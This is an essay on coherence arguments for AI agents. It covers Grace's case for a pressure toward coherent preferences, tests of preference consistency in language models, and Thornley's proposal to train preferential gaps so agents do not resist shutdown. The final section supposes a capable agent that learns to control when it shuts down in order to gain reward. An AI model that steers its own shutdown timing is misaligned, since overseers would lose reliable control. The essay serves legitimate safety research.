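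A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligence to belong to the restricted class of maximizers. The theorems do not provide a reason, but facts about how people build AI might. Developers often train systems by rewarding results, and people want agents that can achieve things in the world. These are good reasons to expect many AI agents to care about outcomes. Once they do, coherence arguments help explain how they will act.

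### A pressure toward coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) agrees that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but argues that coherence can still make some behavior more likely. An outside observer might be able to invent a utility function that fits an agent's actions even when the agent's actual preferences conflict.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant bot offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that can't be used for morning classes. The bot has a reason to change if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and merely weighs them differently from one offer to the next, though it may instead have wanted exactly this sequence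 of events.

Grace identifies three ways such losses could make agents more coherent. An agent might revise its own preferences, its designers or training process might favor more coherent versions, or coherent agents might outcompete others. Grace expects these changes to be small corrections. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one elaborate sequence of trades. It will usually also become better at pursuing its goals, because it stops working against itself.

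AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to correct its inconsistent preferences: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, see the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. The third condition might not hold, since an agent with circular preferences might conclude that losing money is good because it results from a series of exchanges that each seemed good. Grace also notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, though AI systems may be much easier to modify.

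Grace's argument convincingly answers Shah's objection if it is read as a claim about likely behavior, and Grace accepts Shah's claim about what is logically possible. The argument gives less reason to expect gaps in an agent's preferences to disappear. An agent that follows Thornley's policy loses nothing in a series of trades it can foresee, so those trades create no pressure to close the gaps. There is still pressure where an agent can gain by coordinating its choices across different possible situations.

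### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between two at a time by answering A or B. They repeated the question for the same pair, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

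They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with a standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If these utilities predict the choices well, the preferences have a consistent order.

Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle like the one in the pizza example. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so this is strong evidence of order. There could still be many exploitable cycles, because 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, and 1% of them is about 207,000. Mazeika and colleagues also report that in larger models the utility of a lottery is closer to the average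 utility of its possible outcomes.

The evidence about completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent may choose each option half the time either because it is indifferent, which is consistent with complete preferences, or because it has a preferential gap, which is not. Since the models could not decline to answer, the test can't distinguish indifference from a gap.

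A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either. Suppose A has an average utility of 0 and A+ an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, while B has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula predicts that A+ beats A more than 99.9% of the time, but that B has a nearly even chance against both. An agent with a gap might choose this way, although the formula represents its liking for B as varying a great deal. A better test would be to find pairs of options that a model picks about equally often, improve one option slightly, and check whether the choice becomes decisive.

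It is also unclear whether such answers reveal stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the preferences leading models express about cultural questions often change with the format of the question. Averaging over both orders of the options can hide this, because a model that always answers "A" would choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent between everything. Such a bias cannot explain the decisive and orderly preferences of the largest models, but those preferences could still depend on the forced-choice format.

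The results support the prediction that more capable systems have more consistent preferences, but they don't show that coherence pressure is the cause. Larger models may give more consistent answers to all kinds of questions, including questions about their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measured what models say they prefer, whereas coherence arguments are mainly about what agents do when they have something to lose.

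### Agents with deliberate gaps

If capable agents can have incomplete preferences, developers might be able to use the gaps in those preferences to make the agents safer. Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time. Such an agent would rather do an hour's work well than badly, but would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two. It would therefore have no reason to spend effort delaying shutdown.

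A preferential gap between one hour and two can persist when one option improves slightly. Indifference would not be enough, because an indifferent agent would start to resist shutdown as soon as the second hour offered something slightly better.

In 2024 Thornley and four colleagues tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays shutdown. During training, each agent went through the same world many times, and its reward fell whenever it repeated a run length it had already chosen often. The reward for coins was the number collected divided by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so longer runs had no advantage just because they offered more coins. Since the agent could not remember earlier runs, its best policy was to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

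The trained agents chose between lengths almost as evenly as possible, measured by Shannon entropy, and still collected coins effectively. This shows the training method can work, but agents this simple provide little evidence about systems that can reason about their own shutdown.

Whether the agents seem to have gaps in their preferences also depends on what counts as an outcome. They behave as if they had gaps when each run is an outcome, but they maximize the expected total of the adjusted reward when the outcome is the whole series of runs.

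A more capable agent might also notice that choosing at random wastes coins. Suppose it is equally likely to face either of two worlds. A short run yields 1 coin in the first world and 2 in the second, while a long run yields 3 coins in both. If the agent chooses the length at random, half its runs are short and yield 1.5 coins on average. If it always chooses the long run in the first world and the short run in the second, half its runs are still short, but each short run yields 2 coins. The second plan is better by the agent's own standards, because short runs are just as likely and yield more. But this plan requires the agent to control when it shuts down in each world, which the gaps were supposed to give it no reason to do. Tests in one world at a time would not reveal this problem.
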